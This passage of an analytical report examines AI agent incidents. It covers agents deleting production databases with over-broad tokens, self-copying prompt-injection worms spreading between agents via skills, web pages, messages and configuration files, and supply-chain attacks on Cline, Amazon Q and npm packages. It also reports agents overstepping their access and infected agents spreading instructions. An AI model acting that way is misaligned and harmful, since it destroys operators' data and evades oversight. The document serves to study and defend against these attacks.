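The second case, from April 2026, is better documented because the cloud provider published its own account. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine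 seconds.

The agent had found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and that he said Railway never warned him it could do anything else. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's interface authenticated the request and carried it out, as it would have for any automated script. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that the agent used deleted it immediately.

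Rental staff could not match arriving customers with their bookings. Crane believed the recent backups had been deleted with the volume and the newest usable copy was three months old, but Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere and restored all the data. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, told TechRound that recovery took about 30 minutes once engineers began. Yet more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS seems to have spent most of the outage waiting for that answer. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used.

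Press coverage of both cases focused on the agents' "confessions". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but the model generated it after the event, and Replit's agent was wrong even about the rollback, which could be checked. Abdelwahab's account of the token and the request is stronger evidence of what happened.

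### Whether these are ordinary access-control failures

Amazon has argued that such incidents are nothing new. In December 2025 an outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, citing unnamed employees, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours. Kiro normally needed two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

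Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event briefly interrupted one service in one of its 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 took a similar line in October 2026, when it investigated the loss of a finished season and blamed "the human factor". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats a claim by the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources that an agent with access to a production server had deleted the season, but the agent's role remains unproven. Nobody disputes that the backup failed, and the producers have to edit the season again from the raw footage.

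Much of the objection is right. PocketOS's token, Replit's access to production and Kiro's reported role all carried more authority than the work required. Security staff have warned against such faults for decades, and Hardy described the underlying confusion in 1988. Amazon's own remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production, would restrain a careless engineer just as well. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but this doesn't refute the objection because the count can't show that agents have more accidents than people do.

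Any tool could cause the same failure, but some are more likely to than others. If PocketOS had given its token to a conventional script that adds and removes domains, the script would have had the same excessive authority. It could still have run for years without deleting a database, because it would have contained no command to do so. The agent ran into an obstacle, found the token in an unrelated file and composed a request that nobody had written in advance. Autonomy makes it more likely that forgotten excess authority will be used, even when no attacker is looking for it.

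Human contractors can improvise too, and organisations have always given some employees more access than they need, trusting them to understand why they are running a command and to hesitate before a destructive one. Abdelwahab says that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that it tends to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. He credits people with too much caution, and Railway has an interest in sharing the blame. Still, the habits that have made excess access tolerable among staff are a poor basis for granting it to an agent.

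Natural-language control lets a stranger's email act as a request, and it also makes an agent harder to test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its input, so a test that passes once may not pass again. Authority also passes through people, software and sub-agents before it reaches the service that must allow or reject the call. And written instructions are easy to mistake for controls. Lemkin's freeze and Crane's project rules both forbade what happened, but they were instructions that a model could fail to follow. A block enforced by the database doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

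The objection fits EchoLeak least well. Automatic image loading is an old kind of web weakness, and closing that channel is ordinary security work. But Copilot's access to the employee's files was not a misconfiguration, because an assistant has to read someone's email and documents to answer questions about them. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. Using these options makes the assistant safer, but it may then miss an email the employee needed it to find.

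## How a compromise passes from one agent to another

The agents that deleted the Replit and PocketOS databases did their damage alone. An agent that shares messages, files or tools with other agents can make them go wrong too, and the harm can then extend beyond what the first agent's credentials allow. How far the harm spreads depends largely on whether the compromised agent passes on a false result, a request, or an instruction that copies itself.

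### Results, requests and self-copying instructions

A false result, such as a wrong figure, can lead other agents that are working normally to do harm, as when the network-defence agents trusted a mistaken alert. The error spreads as other agents build on it, until something contradicts it. Reid and colleagues note that errors in code surface quickly because software can check the output, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. A false result therefore probably spreads further in legal work than in programming.

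A compromise also spreads further if agents defer to one another. In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) describe this with a number λ between 0 and 1, the share of its peers' average behaviour that each agent carries over into its own. If the agents would cause an average harm *h* working separately, following their peers adds λ*h* to that average, the errors those peers took from others add λ²*h*, and so on. The total is *h*/(1 − λ), so at λ = 0.5 the interaction doubles the average harm. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper gives their own views, not the Fed's.

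The little evidence about λ comes from a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), which Nagaraj and Lee summarise. It repeated an older study of herd behaviour with language models in place of finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for the professionals, so they deferred less than people did. But models told to maximise profit started to copy one another when copying was profitable. A deployer can therefore raise λ through its instructions without meaning to. No one has tested whether λ also rises when agents are under pressure.

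A compromised agent can also ask a peer to do something that it cannot do itself. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) gave one agent permission only to handle files and send messages, and gave a second agent permission to run commands and use the network. After they compromised the weaker agent, it sent the attacker's text to the stronger one, which carried out the attacker's actions with its own permissions. This is a version of Hardy's confused deputy, in which a program misuses its authority at a user's request, but here the request comes from another agent. A single request can do great damage because the peer has permissions that the compromised agent lacks, but its effect on other agents ends with the action unless the peer also passes the request on.

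A self-copying instruction leads an agent to act and also to send the instruction to other agents in a form that will affect them in the same way. Researchers call an agent that carries such an instruction infected, and each step from one agent to the next a hop. After the first hop, neither the attacker nor the first agent has to do anything more, so switching off the first agent doesn't end the outbreak.

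### The first self-copying prompts

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated such an instruction in 2024 and called it Morris II, after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988. They targeted email assistants that look up stored messages when drafting a reply. If an assistant retrieved a malicious email, it could copy the instruction into its reply, which then entered the recipient's store of messages. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that the assistants were simplified and that the infection stopped once an assistant no longer retrieved the malicious email.

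Later in 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari applied the idea to agents that work together in one system. In their attack, called Prompt Infection, a malicious prompt passes from agent to agent through the messages they exchange.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) observe that several early attacks relied on shared memory that stored incoming text word for word. The system did the copying, so the attacker didn't have to get an agent to repeat anything. It remained unclear whether agents would copy an instruction themselves or whether the infection would survive a restart.

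### How the 2026 experiments worked

Three studies from March to August 2026 addressed both points. Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and that has more than 40,000 active installations. They ran several unmodified copies on one computer and connected them through a simulated chat channel. Their malicious instruction reached a clean agent through a web page, a malicious skill or a direct message. Its harmful part collected information about the computer, wasted computing resources, or fetched further commands from the attacker.

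The researchers tried each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials. An agent counted as infected only if the instruction was in its configuration file after the conversation, the harmful part ran after a restart, and the agent included the instruction in its reply to a routine message in a new channel. The researchers infected the first agent by hand. In 90 further trials, they followed chains of up to five hops.

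Zha and Wang tested three agent frameworks, which they keep anonymous while the developers work on fixes. They checked whether an agent would save the text, read it again later, and send it to another agent that would do the same. They produced a chain of three infected agents in each framework, and another chain of three that crossed from one framework to another over a shared messaging channel, without adapting the attack to the new software.

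In the first of two set-ups, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a team of six coding agents for 30 turns each. The agents shared files and could message each other. The researchers infected one agent with an ideology, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI over humans, and allowed it only to send messages. At the end, a language model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning that it clearly advocated the ideology.

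In the second set-up, a chain, two agents exchanged messages and then lost all record of the conversation except what they had written to files. A judging model looked for files that preserved the content and would probably lead the agent to spread it again. The researchers tested ideologies as well as instructions for actions ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files.

A language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for both set-ups, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. The results therefore come from text selected to work on particular models, mostly Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

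### Surviving restarts and copying

A self-copying instruction, like a falsehood planted in memory, carries over to the next session only if the agent reads it again. OpenClaw loads its configuration files into the model's input at the start of every session, so the agent rereads any instruction copied into them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 90 trials, and in all of them the instruction was still in the configuration file after five restarts.

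The frameworks in Zha and Wang's study also wake their agents on a schedule to check a file of pending tasks. An infected agent reads the instruction at its next scheduled check and can send it on without waiting for a person. The interval between checks therefore largely determines how fast the infection spreads.

How often an infected agent infects the next one depends heavily on which file it saves the instructions in. In the chain experiment, 88% of infected agents saved the action instructions in a file that the software automatically adds to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. These agents infected the next one in 55% of attempts. The other 12% saved the instructions in ordinary files and succeeded in 17% of attempts. Failures usually occurred because the infected agent did not pass the instruction on, so the next agent had no chance to refuse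 it.

The instruction also has to stay intact. A link to a web page or a skill gives each new agent an identical copy. But each model rewords a direct message when passing it on, and Zhang and colleagues saw the wording weaken with each hop, until a coordinator's order became a peer's suggestion.

Ideologies changed even more. One text began by promoting American dominance and, after being passed between agents several times, became a statement that the agents' existence depended on the computers and operating system they ran on. It still spread just as well, but its message was no longer the one its creators wanted. Versions that called for exact copying changed less. Zha and Wang also automated the search for instructions that survive being summarised. They report that these survived better than ordinary text but give no figures.

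### How often each hop succeeds

In *AgentWorm*, 63% of trials passed all three tests, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Malicious skills succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The infected agent could try up to three times on each target, which helped considerably, since the average success rate on the first attempt was only 46%.

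In the longer chains, an infected agent infected the next one 96% of the time through skills, 86% through web pages and 74% through direct messages. If the rate stayed constant along the chain, the chance of completing five hops would be about 82% with skills (0.96⁵) but only 22% with direct messages. The chains appear to have run on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest of the five to infect, so these rates are weak evidence of how easily infection would spread with a more resistant model.

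Zha and Wang report 100% success for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't say how many trials they ran. With only five trials, a true success rate of 55% would still give a perfect score about one time in twenty. Their study shows that an instruction can cross between frameworks, but not how often it would.

In the coding team, harmless ideologies spread more easily than harmful ones. The AI supremacy text spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 32B and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their coding and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not joined. They often wrote files to keep the ideology in place, but they sent a command over the network in only one of 20 trials. When the infected agent could message only one colleague, who then had to infect the rest, few agents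 adopted any ideology.

Instructions to carry out actions spread better along the chain. The first agent passed them on in 61% of attempts, and the rate stayed fairly steady over later hops, averaging about 50% when the two kinds of infected agent are weighted by how common they were. However, the researchers tried several times to get Haiku agents to spread an instruction to leak secrets, but failed.

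*Mind Viruses* also gives an infection rate of about 16% at the third hop, but this figure comes from a diagram explaining the method, not from an experiment. The diagram shows six meetings per hop, and one of the six succeeds at the third hop. The rate is for that hop alone. The researchers hold the same number of meetings at every hop and divide them among the agents infected at the previous one, so earlier failures don't lower the rate. It would be easy to mistake the figure for a cumulative rate, because the chance of three successful hops in a row at the measured rates happens to be about the same (0.61 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%).

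A more capable model is not always safer. Sonnet 4.6 refused to start spreading the instructions and warned the other agent about them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action instructions as the smaller Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted the AI supremacy text in the coding team. The models named in the three studies are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which resist ordinary injections better than their predecessors, so current rates may be lower.

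### Which defences stopped the spread

In the chain experiment, infections almost disappeared after Papadopoulos and colleagues added a one-paragraph warning to the agents' standing instructions about patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. The warning still worked when the researchers evolved new infectious instructions specifically to beat it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the infectious instruction from its own files.

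Written rules worked less well against *AgentWorm*. General advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate on four models from 65% to 55%. Telling agents to treat outside content as data, not instructions, brought it to 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. A rule against changing their own configuration at the request of a message, web page or skill lowered it to 37%. Agents often read this rule and the attacker's instruction in the same file, and followed the attacker's because it gave more specific steps.

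The two studies used different models, attacks and warnings, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. The malicious skills don't fully explain the gap in results, since direct messages still succeeded 35% of the time against the strictest rule. A written warning may work very well for one combination of model and attack and poorly for another, so a deployer can't assume that the near-total protection in *Mind Viruses* will carry over to its own agents.

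Zhang and colleagues also tried restrictions that don't depend on the model's cooperation. When they limited the commands that an agent could run, the harmful part of the instruction never ran, but the instruction still reached the configuration file in 75% of trials and passed to other agents in 70%, so infected agents looked harmless while they infected others. A sandbox, a closed environment that discards file changes when the session ends, reduced all three measures to zero. None of the 82 configuration files the researchers could read in public repositories had a sandbox switched on, though people who publish their files may not be typical users. A sandbox presumably also discards changes that the owner wanted to keep.

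That zero may also slightly understate the spread. *AgentWorm* measured it in a fresh session, after the sandbox had discarded any changes, so it could have missed an agent that forwarded the instruction as soon as it read it. When Zha and Wang stopped agents from writing files, the instruction no longer persisted but could still spread. When they blocked messages, it could no longer spread but could still persist. Only minimal permissions prevented both, and they also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

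Zha and Wang propose tracking untrusted text instead. Their system marks any file that an agent writes after reading outside content, and refuses to load a marked file while the agent can take risky actions, such as sending messages. If the agent has to read something untrusted, the system takes those abilities away. They tried it on only one framework, where it blocked all the attack chains they had demonstrated.

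They also prove that no instruction can complete its cycle under these rules, provided the software catches every relevant read and marks every affected file. Meeting those conditions in real software is difficult. They have not yet published measurements of how much the system slows an agent.

### The branching number

The branching number is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. Call it *R*, and suppose that an outbreak starts with a single agent. On average that agent compromises *R* others, those compromise *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected size of the outbreak, including the first agent, is

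1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

If *R* is above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last, and the outbreak can keep growing until few new agents are left to compromise.

Nagaraj and Lee split the number into two parts, because a compromise can move between agents along two kinds of connection. Technical contacts are agents that it can reach through something like a shared credential or tool. Conversational contacts are agents that will read what the compromised agent writes. An agent has *c* technical contacts on average, and each becomes compromised with probability *q*. It has *c′* conversational contacts, and each accepts a harmful request with probability *p*. The branching number is then

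*R* = *cq* + *c′p*.

Suppose that a company's agents have an average of four technical contacts and five conversational ones, with *q* = 0.15 and *p* = 0.1. The technical part is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 and the conversational part is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. A security team that checked only one part would wrongly conclude that outbreaks die out, because each part is below 1.

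If the company cuts the technical contacts from four to two, the number falls to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the expected outbreak is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. Cutting the conversational contacts from five to two would have the same effect, since 0.6 + 0.2 is also 0.8.

A number above 1 does not make a large outbreak certain. In the random network that Nagaraj and Lee use, the share of agents *S* that a large outbreak reaches satisfies

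*S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*).

At *R* = 1.1, *S* is about 18%, which is also the chance that one compromised agent, chosen at random, starts a large outbreak. The other 82% of the time, the first few attempts fail and the outbreak ends by itself. At *R* = 1.6, *S* rises to 64%.

Cutting technical links can't stop the spread if *c′p* alone is above 1. If *p* in the example were 0.25, the conversational part would be 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, and the company would still be above the threshold after removing every technical link between its agents. Dividing the network into isolated segments would not help either if agents in different segments could still message each other. Nagaraj and Lee think this is easy to overlook because the usual network controls aren't designed to limit which agents can talk to each other or how readily they comply.

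The sum depends on the assumption that an agent talked into a harmful action can also spread the compromise technically. If such an agent can only pass on the conversation, a chain that has switched to the conversational route can't switch back, and an outbreak can keep growing only if *cq* or *c′p* exceeds 1 by itself. The invented company, with 0.6 and 0.5, would then have been below the threshold before it cut anything.

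Nagaraj and Lee think their assumption usually holds in a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often writing something other agents will read. They recommend the sum in any case, because it raises the alarm earlier. Their parameter values are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real agents.

The chain experiment in *Mind Viruses* has only conversational contacts, so *cq* is zero and the threshold becomes *c′p* > 1, or *c′* > 1/*p*. Papadopoulos and colleagues state this as the rule that an infection tends to grow if each infected agent interacts with more than 1/*p* others. The table applies this rule to the measured rates per hop.

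| Experiment | Chance of infecting the next agent | Contacts above which infection grows |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, malicious skill | 96% | 1.04 |
| Zhang and colleagues, web page | 86% | 1.16 |
| Zhang and colleagues, direct message | 74% | 1.35 |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, first agent | 61% | 1.64 |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, instruction in the automatically loaded file | 55% | 1.82 |
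| Papadopoulos and colleagues, instruction in another file | 17% | 5.88 |

Only contacts with clean agents count, because an agent can't infect a peer twice. In a small team whose members talk only to each other, an infected agent soon runs out of clean contacts, whatever the value of *p*. However, an orchestrator that exchanges messages with 50 sub-agents is more likely to become infected than any one of them, and can then infect far more agents. An outbreak can therefore grow in a network where some agents have many more contacts than others, even if the average number of contacts seems too low to sustain it.

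Zhang and colleagues use a similar calculation to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assume each agent meets five others per cycle and multiply this by the success rate, which gives 2.0 new infections per infected agent per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. These are not quite branching numbers, because an agent that stays infected for several cycles can infect more agents in total.

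The projection settles at 95% or more of all agents infected if owners clean up 5% of the infected agents per cycle, and at 37–58% if they clean up half. With one contact per cycle and the average success rate, however, cleaning up half ends the outbreak. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of contacts, which the researchers assumed and did not observe.

### What laboratory networks leave out

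Papadopoulos and colleagues let their agents talk freely for ten or more turns, and they acknowledge that real agents may interact much less. The laboratory agents also had little else to do. In the chain experiment, agents with coding tasks spread the instructions less, mainly because infected agents worked on their project files and did not pass the instructions on. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers presented the messages as coming from a social network.

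Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The process that had produced successful instructions for the chain produced none for the copy. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and infected agents reposted weakened versions that did not spread further. The researchers achieved moderate spread only with Gemini 3 Flash, and only by adding a conventional computer virus that rewrote an agent's files directly. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

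These networks also have no people in them. *AgentWorm* acknowledges that a person reading a busy channel might notice and step in when one agent asks another to change its configuration. It expects real infections to spread more slowly than the ones it tested and to succeed less often at each hop.

The experiments may also understate the risk. *Mind Viruses* gave its agents little time and few tools, and did not combine its text with known methods of breaking a model's safeguards. A real attacker could use those methods and keep trying for months.

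An attacker may not need self-copying instructions to reach many agents. In many current systems, controlling one agent already gives access to the machine the others run on, and an attacker can reach agents on a social network by posting many messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect self-copying instructions to become more useful to attackers as companies adopt specialised agents, because an attacker may then have to go through several agents to reach the one with the right permissions.

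## How a compromise spreads through shared software, data and credentials

A compromise can spread between agents that never exchange a message. A compromised agent can write to something others trust, such as a code repository, a configuration file or a customer record. Another agent, a conventional program or a person who has never used an agent may later load it.

The time between a compromised agent writing a file and a program loading it delays discovery. The damage appears on someone else's machine, where the log shows only that a program opened a file it opens every day. The agent may have finished its task weeks earlier, and switching it off does not remove what it wrote.

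### From a coding agent to strangers' computers

Most software relies on packages, which are reusable code that other people maintain. Developers download them from a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Packages often depend on other packages, so a project usually contains code that its developers never chose.

Suppose an attacker hijacks a coding agent that has permission to publish releases. The agent adds a few lines to a package's source code. A build system, which turns source code into finished releases, includes the change in a new version and signs in to the package registry with a publishing credential. The registry accepts the version because the credential is valid. Other projects' build systems then download it, often automatically, because many projects accept the newest compatible version. npm can run a script from the package during installation, so the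 attacker's code may run before anybody opens the program. Those projects then deliver the code to their own users.

At each stage, software checks where the code came from, but no stage requires a check of what the new code does. Agents can also receive compromised code. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents that load new packages while they work are more exposed to untrusted code.

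### The altered Cline package

An agent doesn't need publishing rights to compromise published software if it shares a resource with a system that has them. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, had this weakness. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an altered version of its command-line program on npm. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

In December 2025, Cline set up an automated workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub to sort incoming problem reports. The workflow passed each report to Claude, which could run commands on a temporary machine. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore attempt a prompt injection by filing a report.

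The agent could read Cline's source code but not change it. However, its workflow and the nightly release workflow shared a cache, which stores files to speed up later runs. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache. The release workflow would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's GitHub permissions would have seen nothing that allowed it to publish software.

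The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. But Cline deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token still worked eight days later, when a third party used it to publish the altered version.

That version was the same program as before, except that it also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Zhang and colleagues infected in their experiments. It stayed available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk. This seems generous, since people are unlikely to secure an agent they don't know they have. But the harm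 was small compared with what the same token would have allowed.

Rizwan explains how an attacker could have reached the token through the agent, but not how the third party actually obtained it, so his account doesn't establish that anyone hijacked the agent. Khan found signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which are consistent with that route but don't prove that the intrusion began with a prompt injection. Rizwan's broader conclusion holds either way. He writes that giving a model command-line access in this setting was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

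### The altered Amazon Q extension

In the Amazon Q incident of July 2025, an attacker tampered with shared software, intending to make AI agents cause the harm. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the build configuration had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included it.

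ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2025-8217* describes injected code designed to call the Amazon Q agent when the extension started. According to the security company Cycode's guide to the OWASP list, the code told the agent to return the computer to a "near-factory state" by deleting local files and cloud resources. The attacker did not need to write a program to find and delete these, because the agent already had the tools to do it.

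AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from working, so the instruction never reached the agent and the code changed no customer's systems. According to SC Media, the attacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Cycode reports more than 950,000 installs of the extension, but that total covers all versions and gives little indication of how many people received version 1.84.0.

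### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma are worms that steal credentials from any machine that installs an infected package. If any of the stolen credentials allow publishing other packages, the worm releases infected versions of those packages, which infect more machines.

heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket dates the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign from 29 April 2026 and suspects a group called TeamPCP. The campaign began with packages related to the business-software company SAP. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* describes a much larger wave in mid-May that also affected packages tied to UiPath, Mistral AI and OpenSearch. According to SC Media's summary of an OWASP review, the first wave compromised more than 170 packages representing over 518 million downloads. The download figure reflects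 the packages' popularity, not how many people downloaded an infected version.

TeamPCP released its toolkit publicly in May, and OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* describes Miasma as a variant of it. On 1 June, researchers disclosed Miasma in packages from the software company Red Hat, and Microsoft (2026) counted 32 of them. The security vendor Securonix (2026) reported a further batch two days later, which included a kit from the voice-AI company Vapi with more than 408,000 monthly downloads.

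The table lists the best-documented episodes. Its first figures come from *Postmortem*, by the maintainers of TanStack, a popular set of web-development packages. For the last row, Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* identifies the malicious change.

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers altered | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | TanStack's npm packages | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes | TanStack |
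| 19 May | Microsoft's durabletask package on PyPI | 3 malicious versions; about 417,000 downloads a month | OpenSourceMalware |
| 1 June | Red Hat's npm packages | 32 packages; about 80,000 downloads a week | Microsoft, Securonix |
| 3 June | Packages from unrelated maintainers | 57 packages | Securonix |
| 5 June | The source repository of durabletask | One identified malicious change; GitHub disabled 73 repositories | Kurmi, OpenSourceMalware |

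The TanStack attacker used a poisoned build cache, an unsafe workflow and a token extracted while the workflow was running, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Cline's cache had a similar weakness, but neither account of the TanStack attack mentions an AI agent. Removing an agent from a build system therefore blocks one way to start this kind of attack but may leave others open.

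Red Hat's packages also carried authentic signatures. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says the company's initial investigation points to a compromised GitHub account, which the attacker used to add code to the source repositories. Red Hat's own release system then built and signed the result. The signatures correctly recorded where the packages came from but couldn't show that the maintainers had approved the code.

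After its incident, Cline adopted the same kind of signed releases and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. These measures would have stopped the person who published in February with only a stolen token, but they would not stop someone who could alter the source code before the build.

Red Hat told customers of its products that they did not need to do anything. It had published no release of the affected web console during the attack, and its release process removes installation scripts. Microsoft recommends that anyone who installed the packages directly from npm replace any credentials the malware might have reached.

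### How quickly a package worm can grow

The branching number also applies to package worms if it counts packages instead of agents. Let *d* be the number of machines that install an infected package per hour, *t* the hours until somebody removes it, and *s* the average number of further packages that the worm can infect from each machine. Then

*R* = *dts*.

Cline's altered package had 4,000 downloads in eight hours, or about 500 per hour. It was not a worm, but that download rate is realistic for one. Suppose that one machine in 1,000 lets a worm infect another package of similar popularity. If each infected package is removed after eight hours, the average number of packages it infects, *R*, is 500 × 8 × 0.001 = 4, so the outbreak can grow. With removal after one hour, *R* is 0.5 and the outbreak tends to die out. The threshold is removal after two hours, when *R* is 1.

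The one-in-1,000 share is invented, and download counts overstate the number of machines because build systems download the same package repeatedly. But the formula shows that removing a package sooner reduces the number of victims and can stop the worm from spreading further.

### People who use no agents

The Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from source code repositories the employees could access. Those repositories included the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates but replaced them as a precaution, so Mac users had to update their OpenAI applications by 12 June, even though their own computers were not infected.

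OpenAI was already introducing settings that make its systems wait before accepting newly published packages, but the two devices had not yet received them. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download.

The response to a compromise can also disrupt people the malware never reached. On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds. One held a component that other organisations use to deploy programs to Microsoft's cloud, so their deployment workflows stopped working. BleepingComputer's *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* reports that all the repositories were later restored and considered safe.

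Accounts of that day conflict. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* treats all 73 repositories as compromised, while Kurmi identifies a malicious change in only one, durabletask, and attributes it to the Miasma campaign. OpenSourceMalware considered the connection to Miasma circumstantial when it first wrote about the shutdown. Microsoft said it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated, so the number of disabled repositories is a poor measure of how far the worm spread.

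### Malware in an assistant's configuration files

The change to durabletask targeted developers who use AI coding assistants. Forkast reports that the change planted five files and carried a false date of 2020, which would make it look old. The payload would steal credentials when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or Visual Studio Code.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI can run commands automatically at the start of a session. Developers use these start-up hooks for routine jobs such as checking software versions. Tenable, a security company, found that both worms search a developer's home directory for the settings files that contain the hooks. If a worm adds its own command, the assistant's software runs it at the start of every session. The altered settings can therefore restart the malware even after the developer deletes the infected package.

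The harness runs the command before the model has processed anything, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would offer no protection. The malware exploits the agent's files without hijacking the agent, although it may then use credentials that the agent also uses.

The file for Cursor instead used indirect prompt injection. It contained instructions for the model to read, and it hijacked the agent only if the model followed them. None of the accounts shows how often this happened. Forkast's claim that poisoned configuration files bypass prompt-level defences entirely is right for start-up hooks but not for the Cursor file.

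A similar flaw affected Amazon Q. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), opening a malicious project could run commands from its configuration files if the user had agreed to trust the project. That condition offers limited protection when the project comes from a repository with a well-known company's name.

None of these accounts shows that a hijacked agent started either worm, but an agent can start such a chain. An Anthropic test agent did so when it published a malicious package on PyPI.

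### Stolen tokens and the Salesloft Drift breach

A compromise can spread between organisations through credentials, even when no software has been altered. Drift, a chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on its customers' websites. It needs access to other systems to save what it learns, particularly to customer records in Salesforce. Each company using Drift grants this access through an OAuth token, a key that lets one service act in another without a password.

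Salesloft later said that an attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens for its customers' connections. Google's threat researchers reported that the attacker used the tokens from 8 to at least 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

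The attacker stole the tokens, and Salesforce accepted the attacker's requests because the tokens were valid. The attacker did not use prompt injection or otherwise manipulate the agent, so better training of the model would have made no difference.

This was arguably an ordinary breach of a software supplier, since any product with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. But agents are useful largely because they can access customers' other systems, and a supplier that runs one agent for hundreds of customers holds credentials for all of them. None of those customers had to make a mistake, beyond trusting the supplier, for their data to be exposed.

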